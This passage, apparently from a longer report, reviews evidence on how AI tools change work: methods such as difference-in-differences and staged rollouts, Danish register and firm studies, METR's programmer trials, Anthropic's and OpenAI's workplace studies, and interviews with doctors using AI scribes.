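Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's: (7 − 10) − (8.5 − 10) = −1.5. Something other than the tool, perhaps a shorter form, saved the non-adopters 1.5 hours. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, a researcher can attribute to AI at most the remaining 1.5 of the 3 hours the adopters saved.

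Nobody can observe whether the two groups would have changed alike without the tool, but researchers can check whether they did in earlier years. Suppose that over the year before the tool, the adopters' paperwork fell from 11 hours to 10 and the non-adopters' from 10.5 to 10. The adopters' hours were already falling by half an hour more. If that difference had continued, AI would account for 1 hour instead of 1.5. Researchers can also run the same calculation on something AI can't have affected, such as time spent driving to clients. If that fell faster among adopters too, the groups differ in some way the researchers haven't accounted for.

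A comparison can pass both checks and still be wrong, because the adopters may have got a better manager in the same month they got the tool. It can also be wrong if the tool affects non-adopters. For example, if adopters send them clear AI-written summaries, the non-adopters' paperwork shrinks too, and the estimate of AI's effect comes out too low.

If workers estimate their own hours, difference-in-differences removes errors that adopters and non-adopters share, such as remembering last year as busier than it was, but not errors that only adopters make, which enthusiasm for the tool is likely to cause.

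Small interview studies are also imprecise. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 3 hours, then with 30 people in each group the margin of error is 1.96 × 3 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 1.5 hours, which is as large as the effect. Halving the margin requires 120 people in each group.

### The Danish surveys and registers

The largest study of this kind on generative AI, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots can readily help with: teachers, journalists, lawyers and other legal staff, software developers, accountants, office clerks, and people who work in marketing, human resources, IT support, customer support or financial advice. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people at randomly drawn workplaces through the digital mailbox that every Dane has for official post. About 25,000 workers at 7,000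 workplaces completed the latest survey, in late 2024. Statistics Denmark could link every answer to monthly records of that person's pay, hours and occupation.

Judging by the survey answers, work had changed a good deal. Forty-three per cent of workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, and only 6 per cent said it banned them. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 per cent of workers had used one at work. Where it encouraged their use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 93 per cent had used one, and 19 per cent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

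About 8 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks without an initiative from their employer, compared with 17 or 18 per cent where there was one. Around 42 per cent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, 35 per cent checking AI output or compliance, and 26 per cent fitting AI into the workplace, for instance by writing rules for its use. Most users (85 per cent) said they spent the time AI saved them on other tasks. About 30 per cent said they spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks or leisure.

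Like Krueger, Humlum and Vestergaard first found that users earned more. In the official records, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 per cent more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement, and other users earned about 4 per cent more. But the whole gap already existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the difference in how the groups' pay had changed since then was close to zero. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect above 2 per cent on earnings or recorded hours. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily, for those who reported saving more than an hour a day, and in each of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are less precise.

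Users' earnings had been rising slightly faster than non-users' before chatbots arrived. The 2 per cent limit comes from a calculation that allows for this difference. The monthly estimates don't allow for it, and can only rule out effects above 3 per cent. An earlier version by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) ruled out effects above 1 per cent and gave an average time saving of 3 per cent, and people still quote those figures.

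The study offers strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on users' pay and recorded hours by late 2024. Work could still have changed in ways these measures don't capture. For example, a salaried accountant who saves an hour and spends it on another file has the same recorded hours and the same pay. The evidence on how work changed within the day, including the new tasks that workers attribute to chatbots, consists of ordinary self-reports with no comparison group.

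Four per cent of non-users also reported new work because of chatbots. Among teachers who didn't use them, the figure was 10 per cent, mostly from dealing with students' use of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard do not think this hid an effect on pay, partly because the 11 occupations together kept a steady share of about 20 per cent of all Danish hours and earnings.

The records do show a change in one outcome. By December 2024, users worked about 4 per cent of a full-time job more in their latest occupation than non-users, relative to November 2022, which means that more of them had recently switched into it. Chatbots may have helped them switch, or people in an unfamiliar job may find chatbots especially useful. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. This is weak evidence about AI's effect, because people often change occupation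 for better pay. It would be fairer to compare them with switchers who didn't use chatbots.

The study also covers early-career jobs, which had declined in several of these occupations. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut their share of early-career workers any more than other workplaces had, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point. Because 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged chatbots, AI adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of an overall fall of about 0.6 points.

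### Later evidence on firms

The Danish records end in December 2024, before most offices had AI agents that could carry out a task from start to finish. In September 2026, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, economists at Denmark's central bank, published *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, with figures that run to late 2025. They used an official survey to find firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They then worked out each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022 and measured how far its employment later departed from that trend.

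Relative to firms without AI, employment at adopting firms was 6 per cent below its path after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025. The whole gap arose because firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff hired less. At adopting firms, employment was 25 per cent below its path in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7 per cent below in others. Wages did not change. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that the bank saw no clear effect on total employment in Denmark, and that one of its governors took this to mean that workers had found jobs at other firms.

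Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, because a firm may adopt AI and hire less as parts of the same strategy. Adopters and non-adopters both kept close to their paths before 2023, but this test of earlier trends is weaker than it looks because the paths were drawn from those same years. A small firm that hired fast after the pandemic and then returned to its normal pace would fall below its path with or without AI.

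These results probably differ from Humlum and Vestergaard's for reasons beyond the extra year of data, since the gap at small firms was already opening in 2023 and 2024. The two studies also define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employer encouraged chatbots, while the other study uses firms' reports of whether they used AI of any kind.

American data even show the opposite. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, used records from the payments company Ramp to identify firms that paid for AI. The heaviest spenders increased employment by about 10 per cent after adoption, and their entry-level staff by 12 per cent. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, instead identified adopters by their job advertisements for people to integrate generative AI. A firm that spends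 heavily on AI or advertises for these specialists probably has money and plans to grow, while a small firm that tries a chatbot may be trying to avoid hiring. Until researchers can separate the effect of AI from firms' reasons for adopting it, a firm's growth after adoption is weak evidence of what AI did.

### Introducing the tool in stages or by lot

An employer can make it easier to tell whether AI caused a change by deciding who gets the tool, and when, without regard to how their work is going. Many firms already introduce software one office at a time. If they choose the order at random, the offices still waiting are a fair comparison for those that have the tool, and everyone eventually gets it. Researchers can interview workers in each office shortly before it gets the tool and again a few months later.

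When offices get an AI tool at different times, researchers have to compare each office with one that is still waiting for it. Suppose office A gets the tool in March, B in June and C in September. By June, A's weekly paperwork has fallen from 10 hours to 8, and over the summer it falls to 7 as people get better at using the tool. B falls from 10 to 8 over the summer, and C stays at 10. Comparing B with C shows that the tool saved B 2 hours, but comparing B with A suggests it saved only 1, because A was still improving. Pooling all the offices in a statistical program can easily introduce this mistake. Waiting offices can also change their behaviour in advance, for example by leaving a post empty because the tool is coming.

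In a randomised trial, other causes of change affect people with and without the tool equally, apart from chance differences. Interviews with participants can then explain the result, and trials of medical note-taking tools have included them. Researchers should interview people from both groups and ask the same questions about their work. If 60 per cent of those with the tool and 45 per cent of those without it say their work has become more intense, the 15-point difference is an effect of being given the tool, within the margin of error. Part of that effect may be on what people say rather than on their work, since they know which group they are in, but the difference is still much better evidence than the 60 per cent alone.

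### Why control groups are vanishing

All these comparisons need people who work without AI, and such people are getting harder to find. The share of Danish firms using AI rose from 15 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2025, and Bonin and colleagues consider the firms that still didn't use it in 2025 too unusual for a credible comparison. In an accounting department, the last non-users may be the people who handle the most confidential files or are about to retire.

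Randomisation doesn't solve this if people refuse to take part, as METR found when it tried to repeat its 2025 trial with programmers. The new experiment began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. As before, METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. In February 2026 METR reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to join. They didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour and on tasks they chose themselves.

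Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, saying, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

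Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI would shorten 60 of them by 10 per cent and the other 40 by 50 per cent, an average saving of 26 per cent. If he withholds 30 of those 40 tasks from a trial, the researchers will measure an average saving of only about 16 per cent, however carefully they randomise the rest.

In METR's data, returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and new developers took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because developers who expected more from AI were staying away from the study. Its pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 may also have kept some away. From its interviews and surveys, METR judged that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that lower pay probably contributed. Without those answers,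 it would have had little reason to suspect that the 4 per cent figure was too low.

Task times were also hard to measure because some developers started an AI agent on one task, worked on another while they waited, and then couldn't say how long the first had taken.

METR is considering shorter experiments, better pay, and a fixed set of tasks for everyone. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise. In its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) says that trials may keep getting more expensive, since the extra effort of working without AI grows as the tools improve.

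In an ordinary firm, people assigned to work without AI are more likely to use it secretly than to refuse the assignment. Suppose a lottery gives an AI tool to half of the accountants. Ninety per cent of the winners use it, but 40 per cent of the losers use a chatbot on their own phones, and the winners spend on average one hour a week less on paperwork than the losers. The lottery changed whether people used AI for only 50 in every 100, so the average saving for those people is 1 ÷ (0.9 − 0.4) = 2 hours a week, assuming that the phone chatbots work as well as the firm's tool. Researchers need to know how many losers used AI to make this correction, which is another reason to make it safe for workers to admit using it.

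Where nearly everyone already uses AI, researchers can still randomise a smaller change, such as training or access to an agent on top of a chatbot. This measures the effect of the training or the agent. Researchers can't infer from the result what the work would be like without any AI, but it may be more useful to an employer deciding what to buy next.

### What workers themselves put down to AI

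Researchers can also ask people directly what AI has done to their careers. The sociologist Jeff Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026. *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* (Dixon, 2026) reports that about 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6 per cent said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, and 9 per cent said they had received a promotion or advancement that they believed was related to AI. On each question, 3 to 4 per cent weren't sure.

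Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reported the first result in its headline as "3% of workers". But everyone in the sample had a job, so the poll missed anyone who had lost one to AI and not found another. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent. Even if every unemployed person had lost a job to AI, which is unrealistic, the total would be about 7 per cent of the workforce (0.959 × 3 + 4.1). This figure still leaves out people who stopped looking for work.

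Polls of people who have lost a job differ widely on how many blame AI. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025) reported that 13 per cent of 139 Americans who had lost a job blamed AI or automation, 73 per cent said it had nothing to do with their loss, and 14 per cent didn't know. A year later, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026), more than half of laid-off workers believed AI was involved, though most had never been told so. The rise from 13 to 53 per cent is too large to attribute to an increase in job losses caused by AI without knowing how the samples and questions differed, though there may well have been such an increase in the second year.

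Workers may blame AI too often. It is constantly in the news, and an employer may tell staff that technology has made their jobs obsolete rather than admit that sales are poor. Workers who already fear losing their job to AI may also blame it for a layoff that had other causes. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that US workers on average put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 per cent.

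Workers may also blame AI too rarely. An accountant whose firm loses a client may never learn that the client now does its books with an AI tool. A graduate who gets no reply to her application can't know that the firm decided to use AI instead of hiring a junior.

Promotions are just as hard to attribute. An accountant who took up AI early may also volunteer for difficult files, and her firm might have promoted her anyway. Danish workers who later used chatbots were already earning more than their colleagues before chatbots existed. Other workers may credit their own talent for work that AI made possible.

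Workers' judgements deserve more trust when they know both the outcome and what led to it. In the Danish survey, 97.7 per cent of chatbot users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings, which fits the pay records. Most people know what they earn and remember why it last went up, but far fewer know why their employer cut a post. An interviewer should therefore ask who told them the reason and what happened to the post's tasks afterwards. If a former colleague now does those tasks without AI, or the firm has advertised the post again, AI probably didn't replace the person who left.

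## What software developers, researchers and business staff report

In August 2025 Anthropic studied its own engineers and researchers using 132 survey responses, 53 interviews and 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It published the results that December as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). About half of the survey respondents answered a post in the company's chat channels, and the rest were among 207 people the researchers messaged directly. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, so staff with strong opinions about Claude are probably over-represented.

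### What Anthropic's engineers handed over and kept

On average, staff said that they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and that it made them 50 per cent more productive, up from 20 per cent. These averages are less precise than they look, because Anthropic's questionnaire asked people to recall the earlier share in bands 20 percentage points wide.

More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, though they may have differed on whether that meant work that needs no checking or work that needs only a glance. In the interviews, engineers said they handed over code that was easy to check, self-contained parts of a project, throwaway scripts and anything they found dull. One usually didn't use Claude for tasks of under ten minutes. Another often found it quicker to do the work themselves than to explain to Claude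 everything they knew about their team's code.

The engineers kept the high-level thinking and the design decisions that depend on knowing the organisation, though many expected to hand over more as models improved. The logs suggest they had already begun to. Between February and August 2025, design and planning rose from 1 to 10 per cent of Claude Code use, and building new features rose from 14 to 37 per cent. These are shares of a sample, so they don't show whether the total amount of such work grew. Per session, Claude Code's longest run without human input rose from about 10 actions to 21, while the number of times a person stepped in fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The logs support what engineers said about handing over longer jobs, but they can't show how carefully anyone read the results.

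Staff estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This work included dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. If they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, it made up roughly 16 per cent of everything they did (0.27 × 0.59). The logs partly support the staff's estimate, since 8.6 per cent of Claude Code tasks fixed small annoyances that people usually put off.

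This new work makes the 50 per cent productivity gain hard to interpret, for the reasons METR gives when it distinguishes speed from value. Anthropic reports that engineers merged 67 per cent more pull requests (changes accepted into a shared program) per day when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. That supports the claim that they produced more, but a pull request that fixes a small annoyance counts as much as one that adds a major feature, and there was no comparison group without the tool.

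Many people said they spent less time on tasks they did with Claude, but some spent much more because they had to fix its code or understand code they hadn't written. Others spent longer because they kept working on problems they would once have abandoned. An interviewer who asks only about time saved would count that extra time as a loss.

### Skills and questions to colleagues

Engineers said they could now do competent work outside their specialism. One back-end engineer surprised the company's designers by building a complex user interface. Another said that a couple of hours working with colleagues in the room could replace a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising.

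The same people worried about getting less practice. One said they had learned how the whole system worked by reading a lot of irrelevant code and documentation while hunting for bugs by hand, whereas Claude now took them straight to the fault. Engineers need programming skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only someone with experience would have recognised the danger. Some engineers occasionally solved a problem without Claude to keep in practice, while others thought they would never need the old skills again. Nobody tested whether anyone's skills had declined.

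Claude had also become the first place employees took their questions. One employee sent it 80 to 90 per cent of their questions, but also asked far more questions than before. For example, someone who used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 40 in total, 85 per cent of them to Claude, still asks colleagues 6. About half of the interviewees said collaboration in their team hadn't changed. A senior engineer was sad that juniors came to him less often, though he thought they got better answers and learned faster.

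Since the engineers weren't anonymous to their employer, their complaints about lost practice and time spent on repairs may deserve more weight than their praise.

### When agents did far more of the programming

A year later, Anthropic's researchers studied the same workplace again. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the AI agents that employees directed were logging six hours for every hour worked by a human. According to Dominguez (2026) in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, the study used personnel records, agent logs, calendars, chat threads, interviewers' notes on job applicants, and conversations with 17 employees.

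In 2025, the engineers talked mostly about which tasks to delegate. By 2026, staff were struggling to keep up with the work they had delegated. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents were waiting for a person 80 per cent of the time in Claude sessions. The title quotes an employee. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They have to leave some of it unread or spend much of the week reading, whereas an engineer who delegates only what is easy to check can look at all of it.

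Much of the new work is managing agents, for example by building tools to monitor them. Its share of employees' interactive Claude sessions rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports this as 22 per cent of employees' *time*, but a share of sessions doesn't show how people spent the rest of their day.

The six-to-one ratio needs similar care because the agents' hours may include time spent waiting, in which case they were active for only about 1.2 of every six hours. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An accountant's calculator sits idle for most of the day, but this doesn't make the accountant a bottleneck. Hochstein sees the findings as an example of an idea safety researchers developed in the 1980s,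 when computers took over the control of dangerous machinery, that automation leaves people with different work, some of it entirely new.

The median employee also spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year before, partly because the company had grown. For technical staff who didn't manage anyone, the rise was 16 per cent. This doesn't contradict the engineers who said in 2025 that they asked colleagues less, because a scheduled meeting is different from a quick question at someone's desk.

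Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools. The rise can't be due to keen users having always been more productive, but it could be due to a new project that also prompted someone to try the tool.

Some jobs changed completely. A team that wrote short texts for the website began having AI write them in the spring of 2026, and switched to writing prompts and tests for Claude. A company that doesn't develop AI, such as a wholesaler, would find it harder to offer its copywriters that kind of job.

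Junior staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires between early 2025 and 2026. The number of juniors hired has probably fallen too, since Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that junior technical vacancies had also dropped sharply since December. The share alone would not show this, because a growing company could hire 27 juniors out of 100 people and later 27 out of 300. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers interviewed by the Guardian shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing had doubts about the motives behind the report and its framing. Hiring records are harder to slant than opinions, but the explanation that AI caused the change comes from a company that sells AI.

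### Fifty-eight companies that use Claude

Anthropic's November 2026 study of its customers, *Working with AI*, is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies and identifies three patterns: automation that management imposes, experiments that staff start, and reorganisation of the work around AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that the companies were all US enterprise customers, from AI start-ups to century-old manufacturers, and that many also used other AI tools. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so percentages from this sample are not estimates for American business. At least 50 of the companies had only one interview, with no second one to confirm or contradict it.

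*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes many of the cases. In one example of automation driven by management, a company introduced an AI tool for approving documents, aiming to double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90 per cent. Some reviewers got through a document in two minutes, but others took more than ten, and managers considered offering gift cards to speed them up. Managers would need an error count for each group to tell whether the slow reviewers were reluctant or careful.

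Automation imposed by management also often needs help from the workers it may replace, because experts have to write the instructions and judge the output. One employee compared cooperating to building their own coffin. Elsewhere, supervisors started the day with AI-written reports on each worker's output and errors, and could ask about a single slow hour.

Most of the bottom-up experiments came from people with no training in programming. A former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles, and a quality inspector at a chemical plant built a program to monitor filtration. Faisal reports that, of about 100 such programs the researchers could classify, 80 per cent automated manual work, such as updating spreadsheets, and 20 per cent replaced existing software.

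Experimenting with AI can create work for other people. Some enthusiasts sent their IT department seven pages of AI-written instructions, a practice that became known as a "Claude grenade". The operations director of a large law firm dropped the idea of building a recruitment dashboard because a ready-made one cost $30 to $100 a month and nobody at the firm could maintain a home-made one. An equipment maker had AI translate its product's interface into ten languages, then withdrew the feature because it had no support staff who spoke them. An interview with the person who built the feature might have recorded that the translation took an afternoon, but not that the company had to withdraw it.

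*Humans in the Loop* (2026), a report by an MIT IPC working group that drew on more than 50 organisations, found that AI uses started by workers give them freedom, but the benefits vary so much that they are hard to measure. Google paid for part of the work.

According to Anthropic, the most valuable uses often involved reorganisation. Some firms merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester so that one person could see a product through. Others moved people to work they had never had time for. A project manager at a construction company used to phone every site each morning and turn the answers into a daily report for clients. An agent now gathers the information, and the manager talks to clients about the bigger problems on their projects. He may miss things that site managers used to mention on the phone, as the accountant did with her department heads.

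The link between value and reorganisation doesn't show that reorganising made AI more valuable. The same interviewees rated AI's value and described the changes, and people who have reorganised a department have a motive to think it was worth the trouble. Firms may also reorganise only around uses that already look promising.

### Who gains, and who isn't hired

Among the uses of AI whose results interviewees described, 55 per cent raised the company's output, 19 per cent cut its costs and 7 per cent benefited employees directly. Only 1 per cent gave employees more rest. In Anthropic's earlier study of 81,000 people with personal accounts, most of those who named a beneficiary named themselves. That study counted people and the company interviews counted uses, but part of the contrast probably comes from whom the researchers asked, because managers can't report time off that their staff conceal.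 One executive in the company interviews discovered that employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs.

The accounts of staffing were more consistent. Most come from 虎嗅网, and the number of companies that hired more comes from *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026).

| What companies said they did because of AI | Companies out of 58 |
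|---|---|
| Hired fewer people than they otherwise would have | About 39 (two-thirds) |
| Hired more people | 10 |
| Cut outside contractors | 9 |
| Dismissed staff who firmly refused to use AI | 5 |
| Abolished posts and laid people off | 2 |

Most of the companies that hired less expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. Neely attributes about a third of the reductions to not replacing people who had resigned. One company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. A financial company cut more than 100 offshore contractors.

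Managers know which posts they left empty, but they can only estimate whether they would have hired more people without AI, and it is easy to say they would have when slow sales may also have reduced hiring. Six start-ups estimated that without AI they would need on average four times as many people, but they might have attempted less work instead of hiring them.

The two-thirds figure is also far from what broader samples have found. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and co-authors surveyed saw no effect on employment. AI improved between the two studies, which may explain some of the difference, but the survey also included firms that made little use of AI, while every company Anthropic interviewed was paying for it. The interviews are useful for showing where to look for effects on employment, since counting only redundancies would have identified just two of the 58 companies.

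### Wider roles in interviews and logs

Engineers who build interfaces and inspectors who write programs are doing work that used to belong to another occupation. OpenAI looked for such work in more than 1.5 million work-related ChatGPT messages from US users between April and July 2026, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI研究：AI正推动员工承担更多跨职业任务* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site East Money. Among about 6,200 workers whom OpenAI followed throughout, tasks outside their own occupation rose from 13.1 to 25.9 per cent of their work with AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Found That AI Is Blurring Career Boundaries* (2026) reported in July that an earlier OpenAI analysis of more than 800,000 work conversations had also suggested that workers were using AI for tasks outside their occupation.

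The share of a worker's ChatGPT tasks that fall outside her occupation can double without her taking on any new tasks. Suppose she brings ChatGPT 100 tasks in April, 13 of them outside her occupation. By July she has moved 50 of her ordinary tasks to another company's AI agent, but still uses ChatGPT for the other 37 and the same 13. Those 13 are now 26 per cent of her ChatGPT tasks. OpenAI can't rule this out from its logs, because they don't include other companies' tools. An interviewer could quickly find out by asking what she does now that she didn't do in April.

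But interviews alone can't show whether the wider roles are limited to a few enthusiasts. Anthropic's engineers and the people Ye and Ranganathan studied in Berkeley's technology company project all worked in technology, while OpenAI's sample came from many occupations. The logs also show a pattern that people might not report. When workers went outside their occupation, they asked for explanations or instructions less often, and supplied background and checked results more often. They may have wanted the finished work more than the skill. If so, an inspector who builds a program this way hasn't become a programmer, and the company still needs someone who can repair it.

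### Where output is hard to check

The engineers at Anthropic could check the AI's work by running the code, an advantage over many other professionals. *Generative AI and Changes to Knowledge Work*, a German study, covered programming, academic research and coaching, selected partly because they differ in how easily people can check results. It drew on 14 interviews with 16 experts, held between May 2023 and March 2024, and on surveys of weekly AI users in Europe and the United States in December 2023. The tools were ChatGPT and similar text generators.

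The programmers used AI for routine code, for suggestions when they needed a solution, and to write documentation they had neglected for lack of time. The documentation resembles the extra work that Anthropic's engineers described two years later. The programmers insisted that they still had to understand the code themselves to avoid errors. Coaches were more cautious. They adapt to one person's situation in conversation, and they cannot run a test on a piece of advice. Research falls somewhere in between, because scientists can check a calculation or a reference but find it harder to judge whether an idea is original. One mathematician told Anthropic's AI interviewer that checking can also use up the time saved.

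The three groups of interviewees are not directly comparable. Seven of the 14 interviews were about programming, mostly with people who did the work. For science, the researchers spoke to experts on plagiarism and good practice, a funder, people in publishing and a computer scientist. For coaching, they spoke to an association, a scientist and one coach. The study therefore gives better evidence of what these professions were debating than of how academics and coaches did their daily work.

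Business staff also find AI output hard to check. The chief investment officer at one company Anthropic interviewed found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. A bad forecast looks like a good one, whereas a program with a serious fault will often crash.

The time AI saves also depends on how much of a job consists of text or code. One of the German interviewees, who connected different software systems, spent only 30 to 40 per cent of the day writing code, and the rest in meetings and on other technical tasks. If AI halved the coding time and changed nothing else, it would save about 17 per cent of such a day. The figure would now be higher because agents have since taken on many of the other technical tasks. But agents can't attend a meeting for someone whose agreement the client wants.

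IT project managers spend even more of their time getting people to agree. Sainio, Kettunen and Abrahamsson (2026), in *Realising the Role of Generative AI Among Project Management Professionals*, interviewed 12 experienced Finnish consultants whom client companies hired to run projects. The researchers submitted their study in December 2025, so the interviews predate the agents of 2026. The consultants used ChatGPT, Microsoft's meeting tools, Google's Gemini and others, mainly for supporting tasks such as presentations, templates, summaries and meeting notes. One used AI to explain technical terms, so that a manager without a technical background could judge how serious a problem was. Another had tried using it to identify the risks of moving a system, but hadn't put it into use. Only one had built automated workflows with agents.

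Clients' rules kept the consultants from using AI more than their own reluctance did. A consultant who pastes a client's plans into a chatbot may break a contract as well as a policy, and the client can end the engagement. Anthropic's engineers were under the opposite pressure, which one of them described in 2026 as a constant push to "use Claude for everything". The difference in how much the two groups used AI therefore reflects their employers and clients as much as it reflects the difference between programming and project management.

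The Finnish consultants agreed that AI would assist them rather than replace them. Sainio and colleagues interpret this as "boundary work", the way members of a profession defend what they regard as theirs. The German finding that experience with AI had helped professionals see the core of their work more clearly and value it more may reflect the same defence. Both groups may be right about what AI can't do, but they were describing the tools of their time and had good reason to hope they were right. Researchers can test such claims by asking each person to name the core tasks of the job, then returning a year later to ask whether a person or AI now does them.

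## What clinicians, social workers, teachers and lawyers report

Doctors, social workers, teachers and lawyers work directly with people and are responsible for what they sign. The best evidence on how AI changes this work comes from medicine, where researchers have studied one tool, the AI scribe, in both interviews and randomised trials.

### From a consultation to a draft note

An AI scribe uses a recording of a consultation to draft the note for the patient's record. The doctor asks the patient for consent and starts the recording on a phone or computer. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and most scribes also try to identify who said what. A language model then rewrites the conversation as a structured note, usually after the patient has left. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it.

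Dictation software only types what the doctor says to it, while an AI scribe also interprets a conversation. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that a scribe can therefore leave out details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up.

### What doctors and nurses say about scribes

Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors in and around Toronto in the autumn of 2024. Before the interviews, they watched five of the doctors with patients and had the other twelve demonstrate how they used their scribe. Ketchersid, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, interviewed 25 physicians at the University of California, Davis, in 2025, including seven who had never used the scribe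 on offer.

Ten of the 17 Toronto doctors said they could listen more actively because they no longer had to type, and twelve said the scribe had lightened their mental load. They could look up a patient's history or order a test while the patient was talking, and one described having a single task at a time as "such a relief". But 15 mentioned the effort of introducing the scribe to patients. One needed 2 to 5 minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit to explain it to a new patient. Seven suspected that some patients held things back because of it, and some doctors didn't bring it up in sensitive appointments.

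The scribe also changed what doctors said aloud. When a patient says "it hurts here", the recording doesn't show where "here" is, so one doctor would reply, "right there on your medial left knee". Several described examinations aloud as they did them, and thought this helped their patients understand more. Doctors can't describe every finding aloud, though. One who felt a lump told the patient it needed further investigation, and waited until afterwards to record how worrying it was.

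Fourteen doctors said their AI scribes left out information that nobody had needed to say aloud. In one visit, a doctor and a patient with metastatic cancer discussed her weight, nutrition and blood pressure. Neither mentioned the cancer because they both knew about it, so it wasn't in the note. Scribes also gave minor remarks too much weight, as when a patient mentioned heartburn in passing and the scribe listed it as the main diagnosis.

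All 17 had to correct errors. They often noticed during a visit that something would need correcting and had to remember it until they had time to fix it. One of them couldn't always tell whether the scribe had invented a remark or they had missed it. Five said they remembered patients less well now that they didn't write the notes. One used to realize they had forgotten some questions when the note they were typing looked too short. With a scribe, the doctor may not notice the gap until the patient has gone.

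Most of the Californian physicians described their approach as "trust but verify", though one admitted to perhaps trusting the AI scribe too much. Another presumed that the scribe handled Pashto correctly, but couldn't check because they didn't speak it. Several trusted their colleagues' notes less than before. One had received a primary care physician's note containing recommendations that would normally come from a surgical specialist, and suspected that the AI had written them and nobody had edited them.

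Ketchersid and colleagues also heard from non-users about why they turned the tool down. Some had templates that already made their notes quick to write, and some didn't want to test an unfinished product without pay. The non-users probably also had fewer notes on which to save time, which may be part of the reason. The scribe was available in clinics, where six of the nine frequent users mainly worked, while all seven non-users divided their time about equally between hospital and clinic.

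Physicians disagreed about who would benefit from faster notes. One liked being able to see more patients and bring in more revenue, while another feared that the clinic would demand the extra visits. Most physicians believed that AI scribes would deprive medical students of one way to learn clinical reasoning, gathering the facts of a case and writing them up. A minority wanted students to start using scribes early because they would have to use such tools anyway.

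In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, a nurse who reads doctors' notes hoped scribes would improve notes that contained "too much copy and paste". One intensive-care doctor pointed out that nobody documented the handover of patients from the operating theatre, so a scribe could create a record of it. These were expectations, so they can't show whether the notes improve.

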